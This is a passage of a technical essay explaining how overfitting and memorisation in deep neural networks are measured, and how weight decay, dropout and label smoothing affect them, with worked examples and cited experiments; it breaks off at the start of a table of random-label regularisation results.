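# Memorisation and Generalisation in Deep Networks: How Overfitting Is Measured and Which Regularisers Suppress It

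## Overfitting, memorisation and the curves used to detect them

A model overfits when its performance on new data gets worse while its fit to its training data keeps improving. It memorises a training example when it fits that example using information specific to it, such as a smudge in the corner of one photograph, rather than patterns shared with other examples. The two often occur together, and older textbooks treated them as nearly the same thing. The difference matters for deep neural networks because they can store much of their training data and still perform well on new data. Whether a network counts as overfitted, and how useful the standard remedies appear, therefore depend on the measure.

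### Training a network

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal passes a photo's pixels through successive layers, which multiply them by weights and apply simple nonlinear functions, and outputs ten scores, one per class. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all ten exponentials. The resulting ten numbers are positive and add up to 1, so they serve as the network's probabilities for the ten classes.

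Training needs labelled photos and a loss, a number that is low when the network's probabilities agree with the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For one photo it equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 2.30 when *p* is 0.1 and 6.91 when *p* is 0.001, and it has no upper limit. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so its loss starts near 2.30.

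Gradient descent then lowers the average loss over the training set step by step. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Each step moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss and *η*, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A run may last for hundreds of epochs, which means that the network processes the same photo hundreds of times. Nothing in the update rule separates a weight change that captures what cats look like from one that captures what this particular photo looks like. Both lower the training loss.

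People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of examples whose highest-probability class is the correct one. *Softmax Regression Implementation*, a chapter of the open online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares accuracy with cross-entropy loss on two examples. In the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.1 and another class 0.6. In the second, the true class gets 0.5, more than any other class. The average loss is (2.30 + 0.69)/2, or about 1.50, and the accuracy is 50%. If the true class's probability in the first example were 0.001, the average loss would rise to 3.80 and the accuracy would still be 50%. A few confident mistakes can therefore raise the loss while accuracy holds steady or even improves.

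### Training, validation and test sets

Low training loss is weak evidence that a model generalises. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorises every answer and scores 100% on recycled questions, but may do badly on new ones. The other learns the patterns and scores 90% on both. An exam made up only of recycled questions would wrongly rank the first student higher.

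Researchers want to know a model's expected error over the whole population from which the data come. They cannot compute it, so they estimate it by withholding some labelled examples from training and measuring the error on those. The estimate is fair only if the withheld examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will later be used on. The difference between performance on the training data and on held-out data is the generalisation gap.

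There are normally two held-out sets. Developers use the validation set to choose settings such as network size, learning rate and number of epochs. Each choice leaks a little information about the validation set into the model, as the *Fundamentals of ML* chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains, and after many rounds of tuning the validation score overstates how well the model performs on new data. The test set is meant to be used once, after all the choices have been made. In practice, research groups have reused the same public test sets for decades, and *Dive into Deep Learning* acknowledges that the accuracies it reports are really validation accuracies.

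### The textbook learning curve

One way to detect overfitting is to plot the loss against the number of epochs, with one line for the training set and one for the validation set. In the textbook picture, both lines fall steeply at first. During this phase the network is underfitted, because it still has general patterns to learn, and whatever helps on the training photos also helps on new ones. The training loss then keeps falling towards zero, while the validation loss flattens, reaches a minimum and starts to rise. After that point the network is overfitting, and the gap between the lines widens with every epoch.

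Early stopping is the obvious response, namely to take the network as it was at the turning point. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, sets out the basic recipe:

1. Split the available data into a training set and a validation set, for example two to one.
2. Train on the first, and measure the error on the second every few epochs.
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
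4. Go back to the weights from that previous check.

Prechelt then explains that the recipe is too simple because real validation curves are jagged. One example, from a small network trained on a data set about glass, has 16 local minima before the error starts to climb steeply at about epoch 400, and the lowest is at epoch 205. A rule that reacts to the first rise would have stopped this run very early. But stopping just after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, would have given a validation error only about 1.1% worse for roughly a seventh of the training time. Practitioners now mostly use a patience rule, which ends training when the validation error has failed to improve by some small amount for a set number of epochs. The software saves copies of the weights (checkpoints) during training and returns the best one.

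According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, early stopping helps little when the labels are correct and the classes are truly distinct, as with cats and dogs. It helps a great deal when labels contain errors or the outcome is partly random, as in predicting which patients will die, because networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones.

The validation curve does not always fall and then rise, although Deep Learning with Python says this happens with any model and any data set. For some networks the curve never rises appreciably, for others the loss starts to rise but the accuracy does not start to fall, and in a few settings a curve that has risen comes down again.

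### How overfitting and memorisation come apart

The textbook chapter also attributes the turning point to the model starting to learn patterns specific to the training data. This is a natural reading, but it conflates two things.

Suppose a training set of 50,000 animal photos includes one cat labelled "dog". After ten epochs the network gives this photo a probability of 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog", so its loss is 3.5. By epoch 60 the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.98, and the loss has dropped to 0.02. Every other cat in the training set pushes the weights the opposite way, so the network must have memorised details of this one photo. Over the same fifty epochs, training on the other 49,999 photos has made the network better at recognising wolves and foxes. Its accuracy on new photos has risen from 90% to 93% and its validation loss has fallen, so held-out measures show no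 overfitting.

The stored mistake might harm predictions for a new cat in nearly the same pose against nearly the same wall. Infinite Faculty's essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the usual intuition, which is that the network bends its predictions close to the memorised example and follows the general pattern everywhere else. Researchers call this benign overfitting, a slightly misleading name because held-out performance need not suffer. Storing an unusual example can even help. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Vitaly Feldman that many regions of a realistic data set contain only a single example, and that a network that stores it will do better when a similar case turns up later.

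The reverse case, overfitting without memorisation, is less familiar. Deep Learning with Python gives the example of a neutral word that appears in 100 film reviews, 54 favourable and 46 unfavourable, purely by chance. A model trained on these reviews picks up the meaningless correlation and overfits, because the resulting weight makes its predictions on new reviews slightly worse. But it has not memorised any single review, since the pattern depends on all 100 and deleting one would barely change it.

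Writers disagree about how overfitting relates to memorisation partly because they define the words differently. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) describes overfitting as sufficient but not necessary for memorisation. The claim that it is not necessary is well supported, since language models reproduce training text without any sign of overfitting. The claim that it is sufficient fails for the film reviews if memorisation means fitting through example-specific information. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, goes further and treats the two as not directly connected, but it uses "overfitting" to mean a large gap between training and validation loss. That wider usage is common but misleading, because the gap can widen while held-out performance is still improving, if training performance improves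 faster. It is better to keep "overfitting" for cases where held-out performance gets worse.

### The classical expectation about model size

Before deep learning, the standard advice was to keep models small relative to the data. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions. If the points are noisy measurements of a straight line, that polynomial will swing wildly between them and predict an eleventh point badly, whereas a straight line would have done well. Statisticians describe the choice of model size as a trade-off between bias, the error from a model too rigid to express the true pattern, and variance, the error from a model so flexible that its predictions depend on which examples were in the sample. As a model grows, bias falls and variance rises, so the error on new data should fall and then rise, tracing a U. Belkin,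 Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a textbook's corollary that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

Large networks often avoid severe overfitting even when they have more weights than training examples, although this view predicts that they should overfit badly, at least without strong restraint. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) observed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that successful networks commonly have far more weights than examples but can still have a remarkably small gap between training and test performance. One network they studied had about 1.6 million weights for 50,000 training images, or about 33 weights per image.

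Part of the puzzle comes from reading too much into the classical argument. If a family of models is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a member that fits the real labels must have found a pattern. A good fit is no longer evidence of a pattern when the family can fit any labels. Dive into Deep Learning notes that low training error for such a model implies neither low nor high error on new data, so only held-out data can show how well it generalises. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, memorises everything and can still generalise. It stores its entire training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. Its training error is always zero, yet with clean labels and enough data it approaches the best possible predictor.

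What remains is to explain why training finds a good solution among the many that fit the data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues propose that a larger family contains smoother functions that pass through all the points, and that common training methods favour these. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes a similar idea central and argues that it was never peculiar to neural networks. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of *x*:

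loss = misfit to the data + Σ *γ*^*j* · *w_j*², with *γ* > 1

where *w_j* is the coefficient of *x* to the power *j*. On points that lie along a line, this model stays close to a line, although it has plenty of terms to spare, because the higher terms cost more than they gain. It uses them only where the data demand it. Wilson calls this a soft bias, as opposed to the hard restriction of a small model. Neither account means that growth is always safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against concluding that larger models always generalise better, and a full theory of when they do is still missing, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

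### Three kinds of measure and three regularisers

Overfitting cannot be judged from a network's size or its training loss alone, so researchers measure it in three main ways. Loss on held-out data, usually cross-entropy, reflects both whether the network is right and how confident it is; some studies report it at the best epoch, others at the last one or as an average over the last few. Accuracy on held-out data counts only right and wrong answers. Direct tests of memorisation examine the training examples themselves. One such test, which *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) writes as a formula, takes the probability that a network predicts an example's label when the example is in the training set, and subtracts the probability that it does so when the example is left out. The mislabelled cat would score close to 1, because hardly any network would call it a dog without having trained on it.

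A regulariser is a change to training meant to improve held-out performance, often with a worse fit to the training data. Early stopping is one, and Becker and colleagues single out three others as well established. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero at every training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. Dropout sets a random fraction of the network's activations, the values passed between layers, to zero at each step, which makes it harder for a prediction to depend on one fragile combination of them. Label smoothing trains the network towards a target that gives the true class slightly less than probability 1 and spreads the remainder over all the classes, so extreme confidence no longer lowers the loss.

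## How weight decay, dropout and label smoothing work

Weight decay acts on a network's weights, dropout on its activations, and label smoothing on the targets. All three make it harder to fit a training example through details that no other example shares. How much harder depends on the method and, for weight decay, also on the optimiser and the architecture. The same weight decay setting can therefore restrain memorisation in one network and have little more effect than a change of learning rate in another.

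### Weight decay as a penalty on large weights

The classical version adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared weights:

*L_λ*(*w*) = *L*(*w*) + (*λ*/2) · Σ *w_j*²

Here *λ* sets the strength. The added term is the L2 penalty, named after the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length of a vector. Its gradient with respect to one weight is *λw*, so the gradient descent step becomes

*w* ← *w* − *η*(∂*L*/∂*w* + *λw*) = (1 − *ηλ*)*w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

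With weight decay, each training step multiplies a weight by a number slightly below 1 and then applies the usual gradient update. A weight that receives no gradient from the data decays exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.9999 per step, and 37% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps. With the same learning rate and a decay of 3.2, the factor is 0.9968, and the weight falls to 37% in about 310 steps.

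Because the penalty grows with the square of each weight, it also favours several small weights over one large one. If two inputs are always equal, weights of 2 and 0 give the same output as weights of 1 and 1, but the squares add up to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

A two-class linear classifier shows why weight decay might hinder memorisation. Suppose it is trained on 50,000 photos with *λ* = 0.0005, and one input equals 1 for a single photo, because of a smudge in its corner, and 0 for all the others. The loss is averaged over all the photos, so its gradient with respect to this input's weight is at most 1/50,000 in size, and it shrinks as the fit improves. The penalty's gradient is *λw*, so the two balance at a weight of at most 1/(50,000 × 0.0005) = 0.04. If 5,000 photos share an input and their gradients all have the same sign, the limit is 5,000 times higher. Weight decay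 therefore sets the lowest limit on weights for features that appear in only one example.

### L2 penalty and decoupled decay under Adam

That calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Many networks, particularly transformers, are trained with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, *m*, and squared gradient, *v*, and moves the weight by *η* · *m*/√*v*. A weight whose gradients are usually about 0.01 therefore moves roughly as far per step as one whose gradients are about 1.

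Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, its gradient *λw* is divided too, so weights with larger gradients are regularised less. For example, with *λ* = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.001, consider two weights that both equal 1 but have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01. The penalty shrinks the first by 0.0000001 per step and the second by 0.00001, a hundred times as much.

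Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that common software libraries implemented the L2 penalty and called it weight decay. Their remedy, AdamW, takes the decay out of the gradient and applies it separately:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m*/√*v* − *ηλw*

(The formula omits a small constant in the denominator and a correction for the first steps.) Every weight now shrinks by the same proportion. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that L2 regularisation and decoupled decay are equivalent for plain gradient descent once *λ* is rescaled by the learning rate, but that no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay for an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately. If those scales stayed fixed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to penalising each squared weight in proportion to that weight's typical gradient size.

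In "Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization", Loshchilov and Hutter compared Adam with decoupled weight decay to Adam with an L2 penalty. They trained a 26-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. Decoupled decay gave a lower test error under each of three learning-rate schedules. Across their image experiments, it reduced test error by about 15% in relative terms. The best decay value also depended less on the learning rate, which made tuning easier.

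A weight decay value is hard to interpret without the learning rate. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) notes that the original AdamW subtracts *λw*, while PyTorch's version subtracts *ηλw*, where *η* is the base learning rate. A decay of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.001 in PyTorch therefore corresponds to 0.0001 in the original. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula with *ηλ* and lists 0.1 as typical for language models.

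The learning rate schedule also affects how much weights decay, because training usually ends with a learning rate far below its peak. If the rate falls from 0.001 to zero along a half cosine, its average is half the peak, and a decay of 0.1 leaves a weight that receives no gradient at 61% of its initial value after 10,000 steps, compared with 37% at a constant rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes multiplying the decay once more by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak, which would leave the weight at 69%. Its reasoning is that decay in modern networks mostly affects the course of training, so keeping the decay strength constant until the last step serves no purpose.

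### Weight decay in layers followed by normalisation

The idea that weight decay mainly affects how training proceeds comes from its interaction with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, subtracts the batch mean from each unit's output and divides by the batch standard deviation. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, instead uses the mean and standard deviation across a layer's units for a single input. In either case, doubling all the weights of the preceding layer doubles its outputs, their mean and their standard deviation, so the normalised result stays the same. The preceding layer is therefore scale-invariant, meaning that only the direction of its weight vector affects the predictions.

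van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew the consequence. Training can make the L2 penalty on such a layer as small as one likes without changing a single prediction, so the penalty does not favour simpler functions. The ceiling of 0.04 in the earlier example loses its meaning too, because a weight of 0.04 works as well as a weight of 4 if all the others in the layer shrink in proportion.

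Decay still has an effect, through the size of the steps. Write the weights as *w* = *αw′*, where *w′* has length 1 and *α* is the length of *w*. The loss depends only on direction, and a step of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the gradient at *w* is 1/*α* times the gradient at *w′*. Leaving decay aside, the update is

*αw′* ← *αw′* − (*η*/*α*) · ∇*L*(*w′*)

and dividing by *α* gives

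*w′* ← *w′* − (*η*/*α*²) · ∇*L*(*w′*)

The direction of the weight vector *w* therefore changes at an effective learning rate of *η*/‖*w*‖². Halving the vector's length quadruples that rate. With Adam, which divides out the size of the gradient, the effective rate is *η*/‖*w*‖.

Without decay, the weight vector *w* of such a layer keeps getting longer. Rescaling *w* does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to *w* and each step lengthens it. For example, a perpendicular step of 0.1 takes a vector of length 1 to length 1.005. This growth lowers the effective learning rate even if the nominal rate is constant. Decay counters the growth, and the length settles where the two effects cancel. At a constant learning rate, it approaches that value exponentially, as *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) derives.

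Kosson and colleagues worked out the balance for AdamW, under the simplifying assumption that random gradient noise dominates the updates. The typical size of a single weight settles at √(*η*/2*λ*), and the weight vector turns per step by an angle of about

√(2*ηλ* · (1 − *β*)/(1 + *β*))

radians, where *β*, usually 0.9, controls how long the running average of gradients remembers. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the typical weight is 0.071 and the vector turns by about 0.19 degrees per step. Raising the decay to 3.2 makes the weights 5.7 times smaller and the turning 5.7 times faster, to about 1.05 degrees. In a normalised layer, strong decay is largely a way of training with bigger steps.

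Under AdamW, the angle does not depend on the size of the gradients, so all layers turn at about the same speed. With Adam and an L2 penalty it does depend on gradient size, and Kosson and colleagues found that turning speeds in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 differed between layers by a factor of about 30. AdamW was about half a percentage point more accurate, and forcing the layers to turn equally fast under Adam with L2 closed most of that gap. They consider this balance between layers to be AdamW's main advantage.

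Direct tests support the learning-rate explanation for convolutional networks. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained networks with batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 classes. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs, whereas with decay it stayed roughly constant between scheduled drops. They then trained a network without decay and, after every epoch, rescaled the weights of each convolutional layer to the length they had at the same epoch of a run with decay. This rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the predictions, and it recovered nearly all of the accuracy that decay had added. *Norm matters* (2018) reports a similar result from correcting the learning rate directly.

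The effective learning rate does not explain how decay affects a classifier's last layer, which turns features into class scores and usually has no normalisation after it. *FixNorm* (2021) points out that whether this layer has decay makes a clear difference to the result. In the rescaling experiment, the gap closed completely only when the last layer also had ordinary decay. Limiting that layer's weights limits how large the class scores can become, so here decay keeps something of its classical role. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) tracked three layers at four decay settings and found that the output layer's weights shrank much less than those of the two scale-invariant layers.

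Transformers fit this account approximately. Kosson and colleagues note that standard transformers are not exactly scale-invariant, though the weights of a GPT-2 language model often turned at close to the predicted speed. Some newer designs also normalise the queries and keys, the vectors that an attention layer compares to determine which parts of the input to combine. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) shows that ideal weight decay directly changes only the length of the weights that produce those vectors, not their direction. It may still have indirect effects, because training steps are finite and the invariance is imperfect.

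D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, offer an explanation that does not depend on normalisation. They trained a ResNet-18 several times with the same decay but different learning rates, ending every run at the same small learning rate. The runs reached the same weight norm and training loss, and so the same penalised loss, but had different test errors. The penalised objective alone therefore cannot explain the benefit of weight decay.

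In their explanation, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its scores. Without decay, the weights therefore grow and the loss approaches zero, as does the random variation between the gradients of different batches. Decay stops the growth, which keeps both the loss and this noise above zero. They conjecture that the noise then leads training to solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of the ImageNet photo collection, the measured sensitivity fell steadily as the product *ηλ* rose, and test error was lowest near *ηλ* = 0.005. These results fit the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

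D'Angelo and colleagues also found the learning-rate effect in a small language model. Language models are normally trained on each text about once, and there is little overfitting to prevent. By adjusting the learning-rate schedule, they reproduced the whole loss curve of runs with decay in a run without it, as long as they used full numerical precision. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that decay slows the growth of sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. In convolutional networks, decay damped the oscillations that appear when sharpness reaches the limit for stable training at a given learning rate. In plain fully connected networks, strong decay kept sharpness well below that limit.

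This affects memorisation less directly than the classical penalty does. Because the effective steps are larger and the noise persists, batches without the smudged photo keep disturbing the weights that encode it, and the network must relearn the photo every epoch. This plausibly weakens memorisation, but it sets no ceiling like the one in the linear example.

### Dropout: random masks and sub-networks

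At each training step, dropout sets every activation in a layer to zero with probability *p*, independently, and divides the survivors by 1 − *p*:

*ã_i* = *m_i* · *a_i*/(1 − *p*), where *m_i* is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise

With *p* = 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes either 0 or 4. With *p* = 0.1, it becomes 0 one time in ten and 2.22 otherwise. The average is 2 in both cases, so the next layer receives inputs of the same average size when dropout is off at test time. Each training example gets a new mask every time it is used. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) calls this rescaled version inverted dropout. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes the original version, which does not rescale the remaining activations during training and uses smaller weights at test time instead. That paper also uses *p* for the probability of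 keeping a unit, so its formulas contain (1 − *p*)/*p* where the ones below contain *p*/(1 − *p*).

Dropout was first meant to break up co-adaptation, which *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, 2012) describes as a feature being useful only in combination with several specific others. *Pruning-induced phases* gives the example of a unit that detects vertical lines and a neighbour that depends on it to recognise the digit 1. If dropout sometimes removes the line detector, other units must learn to help classify the digit. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot in which fifty people must all play their part.

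Suppose the network has memorised the mislabelled cat photo from the first section, but can recognise it only when ten particular units are all active. With *p* = 0.5, all ten stay active in about one pass out of 1,024, so a run of 300 epochs would probably never include such a pass. With *p* = 0.1, they all stay active about 35% of the time, and the combination remains easy to learn.

Srivastava and colleagues also interpret dropout as averaging many networks. A layer with *n* units has 2^*n* possible masks, each of which produces a thinned network. Training with dropout samples from these networks, which share their weights, and the full network used at test time approximates their average. To check this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they averaged the predictions of randomly masked networks. Averaging about 50 matched the full network, and averaging more improved on it by less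 than the random variation.

The squared error of the thinned networks' mean prediction equals their average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, so averaging helps. If one network predicts 2 and another predicts 4 when the true value is 3.5, their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Their mean prediction of 3 has a squared error of 0.25, which is lower by 1, the variance of the two predictions. Dropout trains on the average of the individual errors, so the loss includes that variance and training lowers it.

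### Dropout as a penalty

For linear regression, this variance has an exact formula. Let *x_ij* be the value of feature *j* in example *i*, *y_i* the target for example *i*, and *w_j* the weight of feature *j*. Dropout on the inputs replaces each *x_ij* with *m_ij* · *x_ij*/(1 − *p*).

1. The average of *m*/(1 − *p*) is 1, so the average prediction for example *i* is the ordinary one, Σ_*j* *w_j x_ij*.
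2. The variance of *m*/(1 − *p*) is 1/(1 − *p*) − 1, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*).
3. The masks are independent, so the variances of the separate terms add up, and the variance of the prediction is *p*/(1 − *p*) · Σ_*j* *w_j*² *x_ij*².
4. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance.

Summing over all examples gives

expected loss = Σ_*i* (*y_i* − Σ_*j* *w_j x_ij*)² + *p*/(1 − *p*) · Σ_*j* ‖*x_j*‖² *w_j*²

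where ‖*x_j*‖² is the sum of the squared values of feature *j* over the training set. Dropout here is an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each feature. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.11 at *p* = 0.1, 1 at *p* = 0.5 and 4 at *p* = 0.8. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) confirms that gradient descent with dropout tends, on average over the masks, to the solution of this penalised problem.

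The weighting by ‖*x_j*‖² distinguishes dropout from weight decay, and the difference bears on memorisation. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier. There the penalty is approximately

½ · *p*/(1 − *p*) · Σ_*i* Σ_*j* *s_i*(1 − *s_i*) *x_ij*² *w_j*²

where *s_i* is the predicted probability for example *i*. The factor *s_i*(1 − *s_i*) is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, so confident predictions cost less. A feature costs nothing on the examples where it is zero. The labels do not appear in the formula, so by this approximation a wrong label costs no more than a right one.

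Wager and colleagues tested dropout's effect on rare features in a simulation with 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. On test examples that contained a useful feature, dropout reached 73% accuracy and an L2 penalty 66%. Dropout's weaker penalty on rare features helps when they carry real information, but it also applies to features like the smudge in the corner of one photo. Suppose dropout with *p* = 0.5 were applied to the earlier classifier with 50,000 examples. For an input that occurs in only one example, where the prediction is undecided, the approximate dropout penalty is equivalent to a weight decay of 0.000005, a hundredth of the 0.0005 used there.

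These formulas do not carry over exactly to deep networks, and Srivastava and colleagues say that the assumptions behind them weaken with every added layer. They also tried multiplying activations by Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the dropout mask, which never removes a unit outright. The errors were similar, at 0.95% against 1.08% for ordinary dropout on MNIST and 12.5% against 12.6% on CIFAR-10. The amount of noise thus seems to matter more than whether units are removed completely, which fits the view of dropout as a penalty better than the literal view that it trains many sub-networks.

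### Label smoothing

An ordinary classification target gives probability 1 to the labelled class and 0 to the rest. Label smoothing mixes it with a uniform distribution over the *K* classes:

target = (1 − *ε*) · *y* + *ε*/*K*

where *y* is the original target and *ε* the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and *ε* = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The loss remains the cross-entropy, now summed over all classes with these targets as weights.

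With ordinary targets, the loss reaches zero only if the logit of the labelled class (its score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities) exceeds the others by an infinite margin, so even a correctly classified example keeps pushing the margin up. With smoothed targets of 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each other class, the loss is lowest when the margin is ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5, and a larger margin increases it. A network that gives the labelled class a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly has a smoothed loss of 0.82, while one that gives it 0.91 has a loss of about 0.50.

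That 0.50 is the lowest value possible:

−0.91 · ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 · ln 0.01 ≈ 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.50

Training losses with and without smoothing are not comparable. A network with a smoothed training loss of 0.55 can fit its training set almost perfectly, whereas one with an ordinary training loss of 0.55 still leaves much unfitted. Comparing the two requires computing the same loss for both, usually the ordinary cross-entropy, but this puts the smoothed network at a disadvantage because it has learned to make less confident predictions. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) summarises a translation experiment in which smoothing raised the standard translation score, BLEU, from 25.3 to 25.8 but worsened perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, from 4.67 to 4.92.

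*MaxSup* (2025) rewrites the smoothed loss as the ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty:

*ε* · (*z*_true − average of all *z*)

where *z* stands for the logits. At the best margin in the ten-class example, the labelled class lies 4.06 above the average, so the penalty is 0.41, and the ordinary cross-entropy of 0.09 makes up the rest of the 0.50. The penalty applies whether or not the network classifies the example correctly. For an example that the network gets wrong, it pushes the labelled class down too, against the pull of the cross-entropy.

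Müller and colleagues studied how label smoothing affects the penultimate layer, whose activations the final layer turns into logits. The logit of a class is high when the activations lie close to a template vector for that class. Label smoothing therefore encourages activations that are close to the right template and equally far from all the others. To check this, they took three classes at a time and projected the activations of training and validation examples onto the plane through the three templates. They used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photos in 1,000 classes. Without smoothing, the examples of each class formed a broad cluster. With *ε* = 0.1, the clusters were tight and sat at the corners of a regular triangle.

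Without label smoothing, the broad clusters contained information about how examples of the same class differed. One photo of a poodle might lie slightly nearer to another class than the next photo did, and smoothing nearly erased such differences. Losing this information hurt distillation, in which a small student network learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had 0.67% test error and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had 0.59% error, but its student had 0.91%.

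The tight clusters could reflect either less memorisation or more. If all cats end up in almost the same place, the penultimate layer carries less information about which cat is in the image, so recovering an individual label from it should be harder. But the network also has to place unusual training examples at the corner with the rest of their class, which may require memorising them. In the CIFAR-100 projections, clusters that were tight on the training set spread towards the centre on the validation set, so the network represented training examples differently from new ones.

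### Fitting an arbitrary label anyway

How much each method slows memorisation is a matter for experiment, but none of them forbids a network to fit an arbitrary label.

In the linear classifier with weight decay, one private input could hold a weight of at most 0.04. Suppose the shared inputs give the mislabelled cat a score of 3 in favour of "cat". When the classifier is undecided, each private input with value 1 contributes 0.02 towards "dog", so 150 of them cancel the score and any more tip the prediction to "dog". A deep network computes many thousands of activations for each photo and can combine them into features that respond to almost no other photo. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of a five-million-image extension of CIFAR-10. When the subsets were small and the networks were trained on them for many passes, weight decay lowered the test error, but the networks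 still reached zero training error.

Dropout does not limit the size of the private weight in that classifier. The weight has no effect on the loss when the mask removes its input, and a larger weight always lowers the loss when the input is present. Dropout protects against memorisation here only because the prediction fails in passes where the input is missing, and the network can make these failures rare by storing the label redundantly. If 20 units can each tip the prediction alone and *p* is 0.5, all of them are missing in about one in a million passes. Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout gave no improvement when they trained a large fully connected network on 100 or 500 MNIST examples. They attributed this to the network having enough parameters to overfit despite the noise.

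Label smoothing only slightly weakens the gradient towards a wrong label that the network has not yet fitted. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target. When the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.03 for a cat mislabelled as a dog, the gradient is −0.97 with the ordinary target of 1 and −0.88 with a smoothed target of 0.91. Smoothing stops the loss from pushing the probability past 0.91, but by then the network has already fitted the label.

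## Random and wrong labels: what a network can memorise

When labels have no connection to the images, a network can fit them only by storing them, so training accuracy above chance directly measures memorisation. The experiment that made this point needed only random labels and training accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a class drawn at random. The images stayed the same, and each one kept its random label throughout training. On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, as well as fully connected networks. On ImageNet they trained the full-size Inception V3. They kept the learning rates and other settings used for the true labels.

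Every network fitted the 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels almost perfectly, with training accuracies between 99.3% and 100%. Inception V3 reached 95.2% training accuracy on 1.28 million ImageNet photos with random labels from 1,000 classes. Test accuracy was at chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The loss started falling later, but then fell quickly. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and started to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photos, possibly because noise images lie further apart than photos of the same class.

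### Switching the regularisers off

For the true labels, Zhang and colleagues switched weight decay, dropout and data augmentation on and off. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as random crops. The test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Regularisers | Small Inception | Small AlexNet | Fully connected, 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
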